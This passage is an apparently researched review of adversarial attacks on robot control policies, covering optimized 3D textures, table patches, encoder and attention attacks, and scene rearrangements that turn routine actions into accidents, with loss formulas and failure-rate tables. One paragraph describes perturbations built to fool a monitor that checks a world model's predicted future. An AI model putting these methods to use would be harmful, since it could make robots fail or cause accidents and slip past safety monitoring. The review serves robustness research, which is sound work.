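The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Take an invented trajectory of three frames, with τ = 0.5 and a speed of 4 just before the first frame:

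| Frame | Speed | Change in speed | Rescaled speed | Rescaled change | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady approach | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Fast movement | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 45% |
| Sudden stop | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45% |

The sudden stop has the lowest speed but is tied for the highest weight, because the score also counts abrupt changes. With τ = 1, the weights would be more even, at about 19%, 40% and 40%.

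An untargeted attack maximizes the weighted sum, across frames, of the distance between the VLA's actions with and without the texture. A targeted attack uses the same weights but reduces the distance between the VLA's actions with the texture and a sequence of actions that the attacker chose.

In a sample run of about 200 steps, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while reaching, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 while carrying the object and 0.20 when putting it down. Softmax weights for a whole run must add up to 1, but these five alone add up to almost 2, so they have presumably been rescaled. The weighting made a moderate difference on OpenVLA, where the average failure rate was 88.1% with it, 82.1% with equal weights and 73.7% with random ones.

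### Colouring vertices instead of pixels

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) describes two common ways to store a surface colouring for differentiable rendering. One attaches colours to the faces of the object's mesh, the network of small triangles that forms its surface. The other wraps a flat picture around the mesh. *Tex3D* optimizes a colour for each vertex, where triangles meet, and fills in the rest by barycentric interpolation. At a point *p* inside a triangle with corner colours $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the colour is

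$$c(p) = \lambda_1 c_1 + \lambda_2 c_2 + \lambda_3 c_3, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 = 1$$

where each λ is between 0 and 1 and grows as *p* gets closer to that corner. The colour therefore changes gradually across the triangle, and no detail can be finer than the mesh. There are also far fewer numbers to optimize. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, while a mesh with 2,000 vertices has 6,000.

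Jiawei Chen and colleagues argue that pixel-level optimization produces irregular patterns that suit only the network under attack. Smoother patterns should transfer better because they cannot rely on such fine detail. Optimizing vertex colours instead of pixels did strengthen the attack when the attacker had the target's weights. With frame weighting in both cases, the switch raised the average failure rate from 82.9% to 88.1% on OpenVLA and from 58.3% to 69.3% on π0.5. This comparison doesn't test transfer, so the benefit against unfamiliar networks is plausible but unmeasured.

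### Failure rates in simulation

Jiawei Chen and colleagues repainted objects such as a black bowl, a milk carton and a plate. They ran 50 trials per task and counted every failure, including those that would have happened anyway. These are the failure rates for untargeted textures:

| Policy | No attack, average | Noise texture, average | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | *Tex3D* average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
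| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 95.8% | 81.1% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 7.2% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 71.8% | 65.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 69.3% |

The paper prints 6.5% as OpenVLA-OFT's average with noise, but its four task groups average 7.2%.

Random noise on the object added only 3 to 7 points, so most of the damage came from optimization. Plain recolouring also did little harm. Painting the object green, red, yellow or blue raised the failure rate by 1.6 to 8.8 points for OpenVLA and 0.8 to 5.1 points for OpenVLA-OFT, depending on the colour and task group.

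The paper's headline failure rate of 96.7% comes from the combination most favourable to the attacker. It is for OpenVLA, the weakest of the four policies without an attack, on the Spatial group of tasks. The attacker had the policy's weights and optimized a targeted texture in simulation. OpenVLA failed 15.6% of these tasks without an attack and 24.6% with noise on the object.

The 96.7% figure counts any failure, so "targeted" describes only how the texture was made. Jiawei Chen and colleagues report that the robot's actions under attack were close to those the attacker intended, with an average difference of 0.0137 on these tasks. They don't report how close the actions were without the texture, or how often the gripper reached the alternative target.

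### Transfer and real objects

In Jiawei Chen and colleagues' tests, textures made on one policy also worked against other policies. Textures made on OpenVLA made π0 fail 34.5–44.1% of trials and π0.5 fail 27.8–36.5%, depending on the task group. Transfer between π0 and π0.5 was stronger, with failure rates of 49.2–63.7%.

Liu and colleagues found no such transfer when they ran the official *Tex3D* code for OpenVLA-OFT and tried the resulting bowl on π0 and π0.5. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the ordinary bowl, 154 with a bowl that had gone through the same processing without an adversarial pattern, and 151 with the optimized bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 159, 159 and 158, respectively. Jiawei Chen and colleagues used OpenVLA rather than OpenVLA-OFT for their transfers to these models, which may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues were also evaluating a rival to their own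 method. Their result makes the transfer claims much less secure, but it doesn't contradict the white-box failure rates.

For the physical test, Jiawei Chen and colleagues 3D-printed objects and used a Franka arm with one ordinary camera, running 100 trials per task. They had optimized the textures over varied poses, viewpoints, distances, brightness, contrast and blur. With the objects in several positions, the robot failed 66.8–67.6% of the time, compared with 40.8–50.8% for flat patches and 49.8–56.6% for patches optimized with expectation over transformation. This supports the claim that textures do more damage than flat patches on this robot. The comparison includes no failure rates for ordinary printed objects or objects with a random texture, so it can't be used to estimate how much damage the optimized pattern did by itself.

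Simulated tests suggest that a texture might have the advantage because it holds up better when the camera angle changes or the object rotates. With patches, the robot's failure rate fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed, and to 63.4% when the object was rotated. With *Tex3D*, it stayed between about 81% and 88% under similar changes.

### One texture for ten tasks

A texture made for one task may not work when the user asks for another. With *UniTexture*, the attacker doesn't need to predict the request, because each repainted object stays in place for all ten tasks in a group. Dai and colleagues optimized separate textures for a plate and a bowl that appear throughout LIBERO's Spatial and Goal groups. Each training batch mixes images and instructions from different tasks, so each texture is optimized for several tasks at once.

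They match the renderers differently from *Tex3D*. Before the attack, their program adjusts the light and material settings until the differentiable renderer reproduces the object's normal appearance in the simulator. It then freezes those settings so that the optimizer can change only the texture.

The attacker chooses a target value for one number in the robot's action, usually the strongest upward command. For OpenVLA, the program makes the matching action bin more probable, as in Taowen Wang and colleagues' targeted patch attack, by lowering this loss:

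$$L_{\text{token}} = -\log p(z_j^{*}\mid \tilde I, \ell)$$

Here $z_j^*$ is the bin for the target value, $\tilde I$ is the image with the repainted object and ℓ is the instruction.

π0.5 produces a continuous action chunk, so the program takes a demonstrated chunk and replaces the vertical movement at every step with the target value. It calls the result *A\** and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = t\varepsilon + (1-t)A^{*}, \qquad u_t = \varepsilon - A^{*}$$

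Here *t* = 1 is pure noise and *t* = 0 is the finished chunk, the reverse of the numbering used earlier for π0. The correct velocity for this path is $u_t$, and the texture's loss compares it with the velocity $v_\theta$ that π0.5 predicts:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[v_\theta(\tilde I,\ell,x_t,t)_{h,j}-(u_t)_{h,j}\right]^2$$

*H* is the number of actions in the chunk, and *j* is the index of the attacked number in each action. The loss leaves out the other numbers. Lowering it pushes π0.5 toward predicting the upward movement for the scene, much as DP-Attacker's targeted loss does for a diffusion policy.

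The table gives success rates over 100 trials per condition. The object was drawn by the differentiable renderer in all three conditions, so the differences come from the object's surface.

| Policy and task group | Repainted object | Original texture | Random noise | *UniTexture* | Upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Plate | 80% | 80% | 53% | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Bowl | 77% | 53% | 25% | −2.4 |
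| OpenVLA, Goal | Plate | 77% | 67% | 58% | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Bowl | 78% | 62% | 29% | 2.5 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Plate | 100% | 97% | 33% | 10.6 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% | 17.9 |
| π0.5, Goal | Plate | 96% | 97% | 77% | 6.6 |
| π0.5, Goal | Bowl | 95% | 95% | 72% | 4.9 |

The last column shows how far *UniTexture* moved the average action upward, on a scale where 100 is a full-strength command. To measure this, the program computed the policy's action with and without the texture at every position the attacked robot reached.

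The noise texture hardly affected π0.5, but it accounts for 24 of the 52 percentage points that OpenVLA lost on Spatial tasks with the bowl. On Goal tasks with the plate, OpenVLA's results with the noise texture and the optimized texture differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance.

Sharing one texture across tasks seems to weaken the attack. π0.5 failed 23–28% of Goal tasks with *UniTexture* but 69.7% with *Tex3D*'s separate textures, although the two attacks also use different losses and test set-ups. According to Dai and colleagues, *Tex3D* changes the image features of π0 and π0.5 as a proxy for their actions, while *UniTexture* targets the actions directly.

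The textures also worked on the other task group without further optimization, and lowered success more than noise did in all eight cases. Textures made on π0.5 transferred to OpenVLA, reducing its success to 26–61%, but π0.5 still succeeded 92–97% of the time with textures made on OpenVLA, about the same as with noise. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Whether the robot still recognises the object

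LIBERO's Spatial instructions refer to a "black bowl", so a robot given a bowl painted red might fail because nothing in the scene fits the description, not because the pattern is adversarial. *Tex3D* addresses this with a recolouring test, in which painting the object red raised OpenVLA's failure rate on Spatial tasks by only 7.6 points. In *UniTexture*'s tests, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of trials with a bowl covered in noise.

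VLAs also often ignore which object the instruction names. In *LangGap* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in only 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object from the usual one. A mismatch between an object's name and its colour is therefore unlikely to cause many failures by itself.

But the policy does have to find the object. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masked the target object in LIBERO's Object tasks. One VLA's success rate fell from 95.8% to 23.0% when black pixels covered the object, and to 50.2% when the object was pixelated. An optimized texture could do similar damage by making the object unrecognisable to the network, even if a person can still recognise it. This would be an adversarial effect, but closer to hiding the object than to taking control of the robot.

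Jiawei Chen and colleagues also tried fainter textures, with colour changes of at most 6% of the full range, and failure rates still rose sharply, so the object doesn't have to look very different to a person. Neither paper tests whether the attacked network can still locate the object, for example by prompting the underlying vision-language model to point to it.

The upward shift reported in *UniTexture* doesn't settle the question either. Without an attack, π0.5's average vertical command on Spatial tasks was 21 units downward, since the arm has to reach down to the table. If the policy could no longer locate the bowl and stopped descending, that alone would produce a large upward shift.

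For π0.5 and the plate on Spatial tasks, Dai and colleagues also made separate textures to push the arm left, right, towards the camera and away from it. Each one shifted the average action in the intended direction, by 3.8 to 5.6 units. Failing to recognise the plate could not explain shifts in opposite directions, so the textures do steer the policy to some extent. These shifts are much smaller than the upward shift of 10.6, so part of the upward shift may come from the arm no longer reaching down. With a downward texture, 91% of trials still succeeded, probably because the arm has to move down anyway.

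### When the gripper covers the texture

The gripper covers part of the texture during the grasp. Both programs use a mask to limit the texture to the object's pixels. If the mask excludes pixels where the gripper covers the object, the hidden parts of the surface do not affect the optimization.

*Tex3D* may give the most weight to frames in which little of the object is visible. Its frame weights peak at the grasp, when the image changes quickly, but they don't account for how much of the object is in view. A frame with only a few textured pixels contributes little to the optimization, however high its weight. The weighting still improved on equal weights overall, perhaps because it also favours the moments just before contact, when most of the object is visible. Multiplying each weight by the number of visible object pixels would be a simple way to test whether accounting for visibility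 helps.

In *UniTexture*'s Spatial tasks, the robot grasps the bowl and places it on the plate, so the gripper closes around only the bowl. The two textures reduced π0.5's success to similar levels, 33% for the plate and 40% for the bowl, so an attack evidently doesn't need a visible pattern on the grasped object. But the plate and bowl also differ in size, shape and role in the task, so this indirect comparison doesn't measure how much the gripper weakens the effect of the bowl's texture. Neither paper reports how much of the object was visible at each stage, or whether the failures began before or after the gripper covered it.

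## One patch placed beneath the object to be grasped

An attacker who can't get hold of a bowl to repaint it can instead put a patterned sheet on the table beneath it. The sheet is almost as close to the gripper as the bowl is, and the attacker can reuse it under other objects. *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) introduced this method as the Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA). The attacker needs the weights of only one policy, the world action model FastWAM. The team tested the finished patches on FastWAM and four other policies.

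### Drawing the patch in both camera images

The patch is a grid of 50 by 50 coloured cells on a square 25 cm wide, so each cell measures 5 mm. For each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long group, the program lays the square beneath the first movable object that the instruction mentions. It then draws the square in the images from the scene camera and the wrist camera:

1. It works out where the square's four corners are in the room and where each camera would show them.
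2. It stretches the pattern over the four-sided shape between those corners, which gives the correct perspective.
3. It applies the depth test described earlier, so that the bowl, the gripper and the arm hide the patch wherever they are in front of it.

Gradients from the visible pixels in both images update the same grid of colours.

The program makes 8,000 updates, each using one recorded moment from each of the ten tasks. It randomly rotates the square on the table and varies its brightness and contrast, but not its position, blur or printed colours.

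In the tests, the simulator renders the patch as a surface that objects can pass through, so it cannot physically obstruct the arm. The patch stays on the table when the robot lifts the object.

A sheet this large can fill most of the wrist camera's view. In the example camera from earlier, it would cover about 8% of the image when seen head-on from 80 cm, but about 80% from 25 cm if nothing were in front of it. Any pattern of that size might disrupt the policy, so the random-patch control is especially important.

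### Comparing the last features before the action

FastWAM represents its chunk of 32 actions as 32 lists of numbers, called hidden features. Its last layer, the readout, uses these features to update the unfinished actions. OAPA compares the features just before the readout with and without the patch, and changes the patch's colours to make the difference as large as possible. The instruction, joint positions and starting noise are the same in both cases.

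Changing these last features affects the actions more directly, because only the readout lies between them and the action update. A change in the image features can fade before it affects the actions, as seems to have happened with EDPA's patches on π0. Another reason to attack at this point is that the loss doesn't specify a wrong action, so a single pattern can be optimized for tasks that require different movements.

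The team made one patch with each of two distances. If *h* stands for the normal features and *h*′ for the features with the patch, the distances are

$$D_R = \frac{\|h'-h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad D_C = 1-\frac{h'\cdot h}{\|h'\|\,\|h\|}$$

$D_R$ measures the size of the change relative to the normal features, and $D_C$ measures only the change in direction. Suppose the normal features are just two numbers, (3, 4):

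| Features with the patch | What changed | Relative size, $D_R$ | Angle, $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | Twice as long, same direction | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | Same length, turned by 16° | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| (−4, 3) | Same length, turned by 90° | 1.41 | 1 |

An optimizer can raise $D_R$ just by making the features larger, but to raise $D_C$ it has to change their direction. This made little difference in the tests, where the robot succeeded in 38% of trials with the $D_R$ patch and 37% with the $D_C$ patch, averaged over the five policies.

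### How much damage any patch would do

The team ran 400 simulated trials per policy and condition, ten for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. The random patch was an unoptimized pattern in the same place on the same surface.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | OAPA, relative size | OAPA, angle | Share of the drop that a random patch also causes |
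|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% | 54% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% | 19% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% | 25% |

The last column is the drop in success caused by the random patch divided by the average drop caused by the two OAPA patches. For π0, success fell by 17 percentage points with a random patch and by 68 with an optimized one, so any patch would cause about a quarter of the drop. For FastWAM, the share is more than half.

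Optimizing the patch made no clear difference on FastWAM's Spatial tasks, where success was 55% with the random patch and 58% and 49% with the optimized OAPA patches. On its Object tasks, success fell from 69% with the random patch to 8–10% with the OAPA patches.

FastWAM is also fragile in other tests. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added random noise of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 to its images. This noise alone reduced its success on the Long tasks from 94% to 52%. A large drop on FastWAM is therefore weak evidence of an adversarial effect unless the study includes a random control.

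The results on the other four policies are more impressive because the attacker used none of their weights. Earlier patches had barely transferred to π0, but these did more damage to π0 than to FastWAM, the policy they were optimized for. These patches are larger and closer to the task than most earlier ones, so the new loss may not be the main reason they transfer better.

### Moving the patch

To measure the effect of placement, the team put the same two patches at three fixed places on the table: lower left, centre and lower right in the scene camera's view. The ranges below cover both patches, and those in the last column also cover all three places.

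| Policy | Random patch beneath the object | OAPA beneath the object | OAPA elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 62% | 33–35% | 73–86% |
| LaWAM | 92% | 37–42% | 80–91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86% | 39–41% | 75–91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 49–50% | 75–87% |
| π0 | 76% | 24–26% | 50–83% |

On every policy, the patches did much less harm when placed away from the object. On FastWAM, an optimized patch elsewhere on the table did less harm than a random patch beneath the object, so placement mattered more than the pattern.

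Policies may be more sensitive to what surrounds the object they are about to grasp, or the patterns may work only in the kind of place they were optimized for. Optimizing a new patch for each of the three places would help distinguish these explanations, but the team did not do this.

In a second test, the team moved the patch from beneath the first object in a task to beneath the second, without changing the pattern. Only six tasks, all from the Long group, have two movable objects. Across the five policies, the robot completed 10 of 300 trials with one patch and 7 of 300 with the other. In 87–90% of the failed trials, it still handled the first object correctly. Videos showed that it usually failed while handling the second.

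The attacker can therefore choose which object the robot mishandles but, unlike with Lee and colleagues' bottle, not where the arm goes instead. The patch was on the table from the start, yet it usually did no harm until the robot turned to the second object. This would make sense if the patch acts mainly through the wrist camera, but testing that would require showing it to one camera at a time.

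The relocation test has no random-patch control, which matters because a random patch beneath the first object reduced π0's success on the Long group from 85% to 44%. The result may also look more selective than it is, because any failure late in a task comes after the first object has been handled correctly.

### Other attacks on world action models

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, attacked the image encoder in October 2026. Several world action models reuse the same public encoder, so an attacker can optimize a patch on it without having the rest of the policy. With *E* as the encoder, *x* as an ordinary image and *x*′ as the image with the patch, the program maximizes the average of

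$$\left\|E(x') - E(x)\right\|_1$$

over just six images from one task. The patch is a digital overlay, 81 by 81 pixels, in the upper left corner of the scene camera's image. It covers 13% of that image, or 6.5% of the scene and wrist images combined.

The optimized patch cut FastWAM's success rate across all 40 LIBERO tasks from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch cut it to 81.45%. The same optimized patch also reduced two versions of another model, DreamWAM, to 1–1.5%, while random patches left them at 85–86%. Most of the damage in these tests therefore came from the optimized pattern.

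The patch works by spreading its effect through the encoder's attention layer, where each part of the image can draw on information from every other part. Less than 1% of the change in the features lies outside the patch's area before that layer, compared with 71% after it. A random patch's effect stays almost entirely within its own area. The optimized patch also shifts the features in nearly the same direction in different scenes, which helps explain why six images were enough.

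Xuanyu Lu and colleagues also ran a placement comparison that the OAPA tests lack. When they moved the finished patch to another corner of the image, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5–95% of trials, about the same as with a random patch there. When they optimized a new patch for each corner, success fell to zero every time. A patch can therefore fail in a new place because it was optimized for a different one, even if the new place is just as vulnerable. This may partly explain why OAPA's patches are weak elsewhere on the table.

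On a real SO-101 arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%, with 50 trials per condition. The paper does not specify whether the team printed the patch or pasted it into the camera image. It shows a run with a white patch of the same size but gives no success rate for that control.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, also posted in October, attacked the point where the policy's action component reads the image. In an attention layer, each part of the image has a key, which helps determine how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. If $Q_i$ is the query from action *i*, and $K_j$ and $V_j$ are the key and value of image part *j*, the action receives

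$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}V_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_i\cdot K_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of each query. A large change in a value has little effect if the action pays no attention to that part of the image. Wu and colleagues therefore make a quick trial patch for each layer and measure how much it strengthens the largest contributions $A_{ij}\|V_j\|$. They then optimize the final patch to change the keys and values in the layers with the strongest response.

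On FastWAM, the policy succeeded in 1.5% of trials with three layers chosen this way, and in 47.5% with the three layers whose keys and values had moved furthest. This supports OAPA's focus on features close to the action, since a large change inside the network does not always affect what the robot does.

The strongest version reduced FastWAM's success on the Long tasks from 92.4% to zero. Patches optimized directly on two other world action models reduced success much less, from 92.4% to 87.2% for LingBot-VA and from 96.8% to 89.2% for Cosmos Policy. The effect on Cosmos Policy may have been small because the overlay appeared only in the scene camera's image. In the masking tests described earlier, that model depended far more on its wrist camera, and OAPA's patches, which both cameras can see, reduced its success to about 40%.

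The real-robot test of PASA-KV used a Piper arm with two cameras. The patch was added digitally to the head camera's image, and the wrist camera's image was unchanged. The robot failed all ten trials on each of three tasks. This shows that the attack can make a real arm fail if the attacker controls its camera stream, but not that a printed patch would work. The test had no random-patch control.

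A monitor might improve safety by rejecting an action when a world action model predicts a future that looks wrong. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this idea with faint changes to the whole image, recomputed whenever the robot planned new actions. One version of the attack also tries to keep the predicted future close to normal. That version reduced one model's success rate from 98.1% to 63%, although random noise of the same strength reduced it to 71%.

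Dai and colleagues found a much stronger attack, which applies the same faint pattern to every image in every task. It reduced success to nearly zero on eight world action models and pushed part of the robot's action towards a value the attacker chose. One version also keeps the predicted future close to normal, and on LIBERO it still left at most 1% success on the two models tested, so a monitor that checks only the predicted future could miss it. Both attacks require access to the camera stream.

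### Four earlier patches under the same conditions

The OAPA tests also included TAPDreamer, PASA-KV, DRIFT (which targets a flow-matching policy's first velocity) and UPA-RFAS (which shifts image features and draws attention to the patch). The team adapted all four to FastWAM and gave them the same training data, size, resolution and placement as OAPA. These are the average success rates over the four LIBERO groups:

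| Policy | Random | UPA-RFAS | TAPDreamer | DRIFT | PASA-KV | OAPA (two patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 62% | 49% | 42% | 41% | 36% | 33–35% |
| LaWAM | 92% | 81% | 89% | 56% | 76% | 37–42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86% | 75% | 82% | 45% | 76% | 39–41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 66% | 85% | 55% | 81% | 49–50% |
| π0 | 76% | 49% | 75% | 35% | 73% | 24–26% |

OAPA did the most damage on average, but on FastWAM its lead over PASA-KV was small enough to be chance. DRIFT came closest on the other policies. OAPA and DRIFT use losses near the policy's output. TAPDreamer and PASA-KV target FastWAM's encoder and internal attention, which may be why their patches did little more damage to π0 than a random patch.

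The comparison gives a better idea of how the losses perform when the patch lies beneath an object than of how strong the original attacks were. TAPDreamer was designed for one fixed place in the image and loses its effect when moved, so it is poorly suited to a patch on the table, which shifts in the wrist camera's view.

Even the ranking of the attacks depends on the set-up. In the OAPA team's tests, FastWAM's success rate on the Long tasks was 11% under DRIFT and 19% under PASA-KV. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on the same tasks, which used a different copy of FastWAM and digital overlays, it was 53% under DRIFT and 0% under PASA-KV.

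A patch's effect can also depend on the random seed used to optimize it. Wu and colleagues made three patches with the same layers and starting pixels but different seeds, which affect the order of the training images. With these patches, FastWAM succeeded in 127, 131 and 11 of 200 trials. The OAPA comparison reports one patch per method, or one per distance for OAPA, so some of the smaller gaps could disappear with another run.

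*One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed versions of both OAPA patches disrupted a real robot. The main text does not give the number of trials or successes, and refers readers to the supplement for the set-up and results.

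## Ordinary objects as distractors: random clutter and deliberate rearrangement

Ordinary household objects can also make a robot fail, with no optimized pattern in view. A distractor, an object the task does not need, may confuse the policy into reaching for the wrong thing. It may also hide the target or block the arm. Its position may even change the consequence of an action. For example, pulling a book off a desk is normally harmless, but it could break a vase placed on top of the book.

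### Random clutter

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, measured how much harm randomly placed clutter does. They tested 6,000 scenes across six tasks from the simulator SIMPLER, such as picking up a Coke can or stacking cubes. For each scene, their program picked 1 to 12 objects from 61 household items and put them at random places within the robot's working area. It left out items that would make the instruction ambiguous, kept a minimum gap between objects, and left room around the target for the gripper. It also discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden from the robot's camera.

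To compare clutter across scenes by more than the number of objects, the team adapted feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. It measures how much colour, contrast and edge orientation vary across an image at several scales, so a bare table scores low and a jumble of differently coloured objects scores high. An object hidden behind another adds nothing to the score, so the team combined the score for the robot's view with one for a view from above.

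Success generally fell as this score rose, though not smoothly. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to average difficulty, but it doesn't account for which object is the target, so two scenes with the same score can differ greatly in difficulty.

The tests covered five VLAs. OpenVLA and Octo ran on only some of the tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor | Trials with any contact |
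|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% |
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline drop of "as much as 34%" is SpatialVLA's loss in percentage points, which is well over half of its original success rate. The first few objects caused most of the harm, and adding more beyond about five made little difference.

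Any contact with a distractor, even a light touch, counts as a collision here, and the robot can still complete the task afterwards. π0 avoided collisions in only about a fifth of its successful trials.

Rasouli and colleagues sorted failures by the stage at which they occurred. In some attempts the robot never reached the target, often because it went for another object. One robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a can of Spam instead of 7UP. In other attempts the robot reached the target but could not grasp it, or failed after grasping it. CogACT was better at reaching the target, and π0 was better at grasping it. Some of π0's failed attempts never came within half a metre of the target, which suggests confusion about the target rather than imprecise movement.

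### Partly hidden targets

The results also separate scenes in which a distractor partly hid the target from those in which the target was fully visible. π0 succeeded with a fully visible target in 34.6% of all trials and with a partly hidden one in 12.4%. These figures add up to its overall success rate of 47%, so they are not success rates within each group. If about a quarter of the scenes had a partly hidden target, π0 would have done equally well in both groups.

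A graph of success rate against the share of the target that was hidden gives better evidence. All the policies did much worse as that share rose to about 20%. Beyond that, success rates roughly levelled off, except for SpatialVLA, which had no successes at the highest level of occlusion.

### How much depends on the image encoder

These five policies differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which part of a policy makes it sensitive to clutter. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only the image encoder. They compared their own encoder, CAIP, with two existing ones, MVP and the encoder from Qwen3.5. CAIP learned mainly from first-person videos of people using their hands, by matching each image to the hand movements that followed. They froze each encoder and trained the rest of the policy on the same demonstrations,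 which contained no distractors.

The test used a real two-armed robot with a red book and a multicoloured toy tower in view. The scores are averages over three tasks with 12 trials each, and they appear to include partial credit.

| Encoder | No distractors | Two distractors | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| MVP | 52% | 10% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 | 36% | 28% | 21% |

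No encoder eliminated the effect of distractors, but the choice of encoder clearly changed how large it was. On the soap-dispensing task, MVP's score fell from 94% to 12.5%, while CAIP's fell only from 100% to 85%. Qwen3.5 lost the smallest share of its score, but on one task it scored only 8% with or without distractors.

### EnvTrap: the same action with a different outcome

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies object arrangements designed to cause an accident. The attacker enters the room before the robot starts and moves objects that are already there, each by at most half a metre. The attacker cannot add objects, change the instruction, or tamper with the network or the cameras, and the task must remain possible.

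Each test uses three versions of a scene. Suppose the instruction is to clear a desk, and the robot has to remove a book:

- In the safe scene, nothing rests on the book.
- In the trap scene, a heavy object stands on the book and will fall when the robot pulls the book away.
- In the null-trap scene, the heavy object stands beside the book. The layout looks about as unusual as the trap, but the usual movement is harmless.

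The null-trap scene serves as a control, like a random patch, by showing whether an unfamiliar layout alone is enough to cause accidents. Every trap also had to pass three checks. It had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot did nothing. The usual action had to cause the accident in the trap scene and complete the task safely in the other two scenes. All five volunteers had to find the layout plausible.

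In simulation, the results for the five action policies were:

| Policy | Safe success, safe scene | Accident, trap scene | Accident, null-trap scene | Actions identical in safe and trap scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 84.3% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0% | 90.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 85.7% |
| Action-chunking policy (ACT) | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 87.1% |
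| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0% | 82.9% |

Two world action models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, did no better, with accident rates of 81% and 86% in the trap scenes.

For most of the action policies, the accident rate in trap scenes is close to the success rate in safe scenes. This would be expected if a policy simply repeats its usual movement, because a movement that would have completed the task now causes the accident. Unlike a patch, a trap relies on the policy moving as it learned to, so greater skill at the ordinary task can make the attack more reliable. π0 had both the highest success rate and the highest accident rate.

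The robot may see the scene correctly and still repeat an action whose consequences have changed. All the models identified the target object in every scene. In a separate check, models answered questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object supports another, much more accurately than questions about what an action would cause. But Zehao Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the robots' behaviour whether a given accident came from poor prediction, perception or execution.

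*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a set of robustness tests built on LIBERO, includes a test that changes whether a container is open or closed, so that the robot may first have to open it. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of these trials. It succeeded in 97% when the container's state was unchanged but hard to tell from the image. The policy evidently had more trouble changing its behaviour than coping with an ambiguous image. However, the 97% does not prove good perception, because a policy that ignores the container's state would also do well in that test.

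People could easily spot the dangers in *EnvTrap*. Ten volunteers judged 30 scenes from a picture and the instruction, and about 96% of their answers were right. They had an advantage because they were asked directly whether the action was safe, while the robots received only the task.

Four of the seven types of trap do not fit the stated threat model well. Two involve a shallow grasp or an overly fast movement, which depend more on the robot's motion than on the layout. Two others involve putting plastic or another unsuitable material in a hot pan or a running microwave, which is dangerous wherever the other objects are. The remaining three clearly depend on position: an object resting on the target, an object in the path of a door, and an obstacle in the arm's path. Across the five action policies, these three caused accidents in 88%, 77% and 84% of trials respectively, so leaving out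 the other four hardly changes the overall rate of 83%.

The traps also worked on real robots, which caused accidents in 82% of trap trials and 1% of null-trap trials (three policies, 420 trials per condition). The robots completed the task in only 59% of safe-scene trials, so a robot can set off a trap even if it often fails at the task.

### Training on more varied clutter

If policies fail because their demonstrations show tidy tables, one response is to train them on untidy ones. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing recorded camera images. Its program, NICE, finds the objects in an image and edits those other than the target in one of three ways: it erases them and fills in the background, gives them a new surface texture, or replaces one with a different object drawn by an image-generating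 model. The target and the layout stay the same, so the recorded actions should still be correct for the edited image.

The team trained four versions of π0 and tested each on a real arm in 216 scenes with 0 to 16 distractors:

| Demonstrations used in training | Success | Collision with a distractor | Reached for the wrong object |
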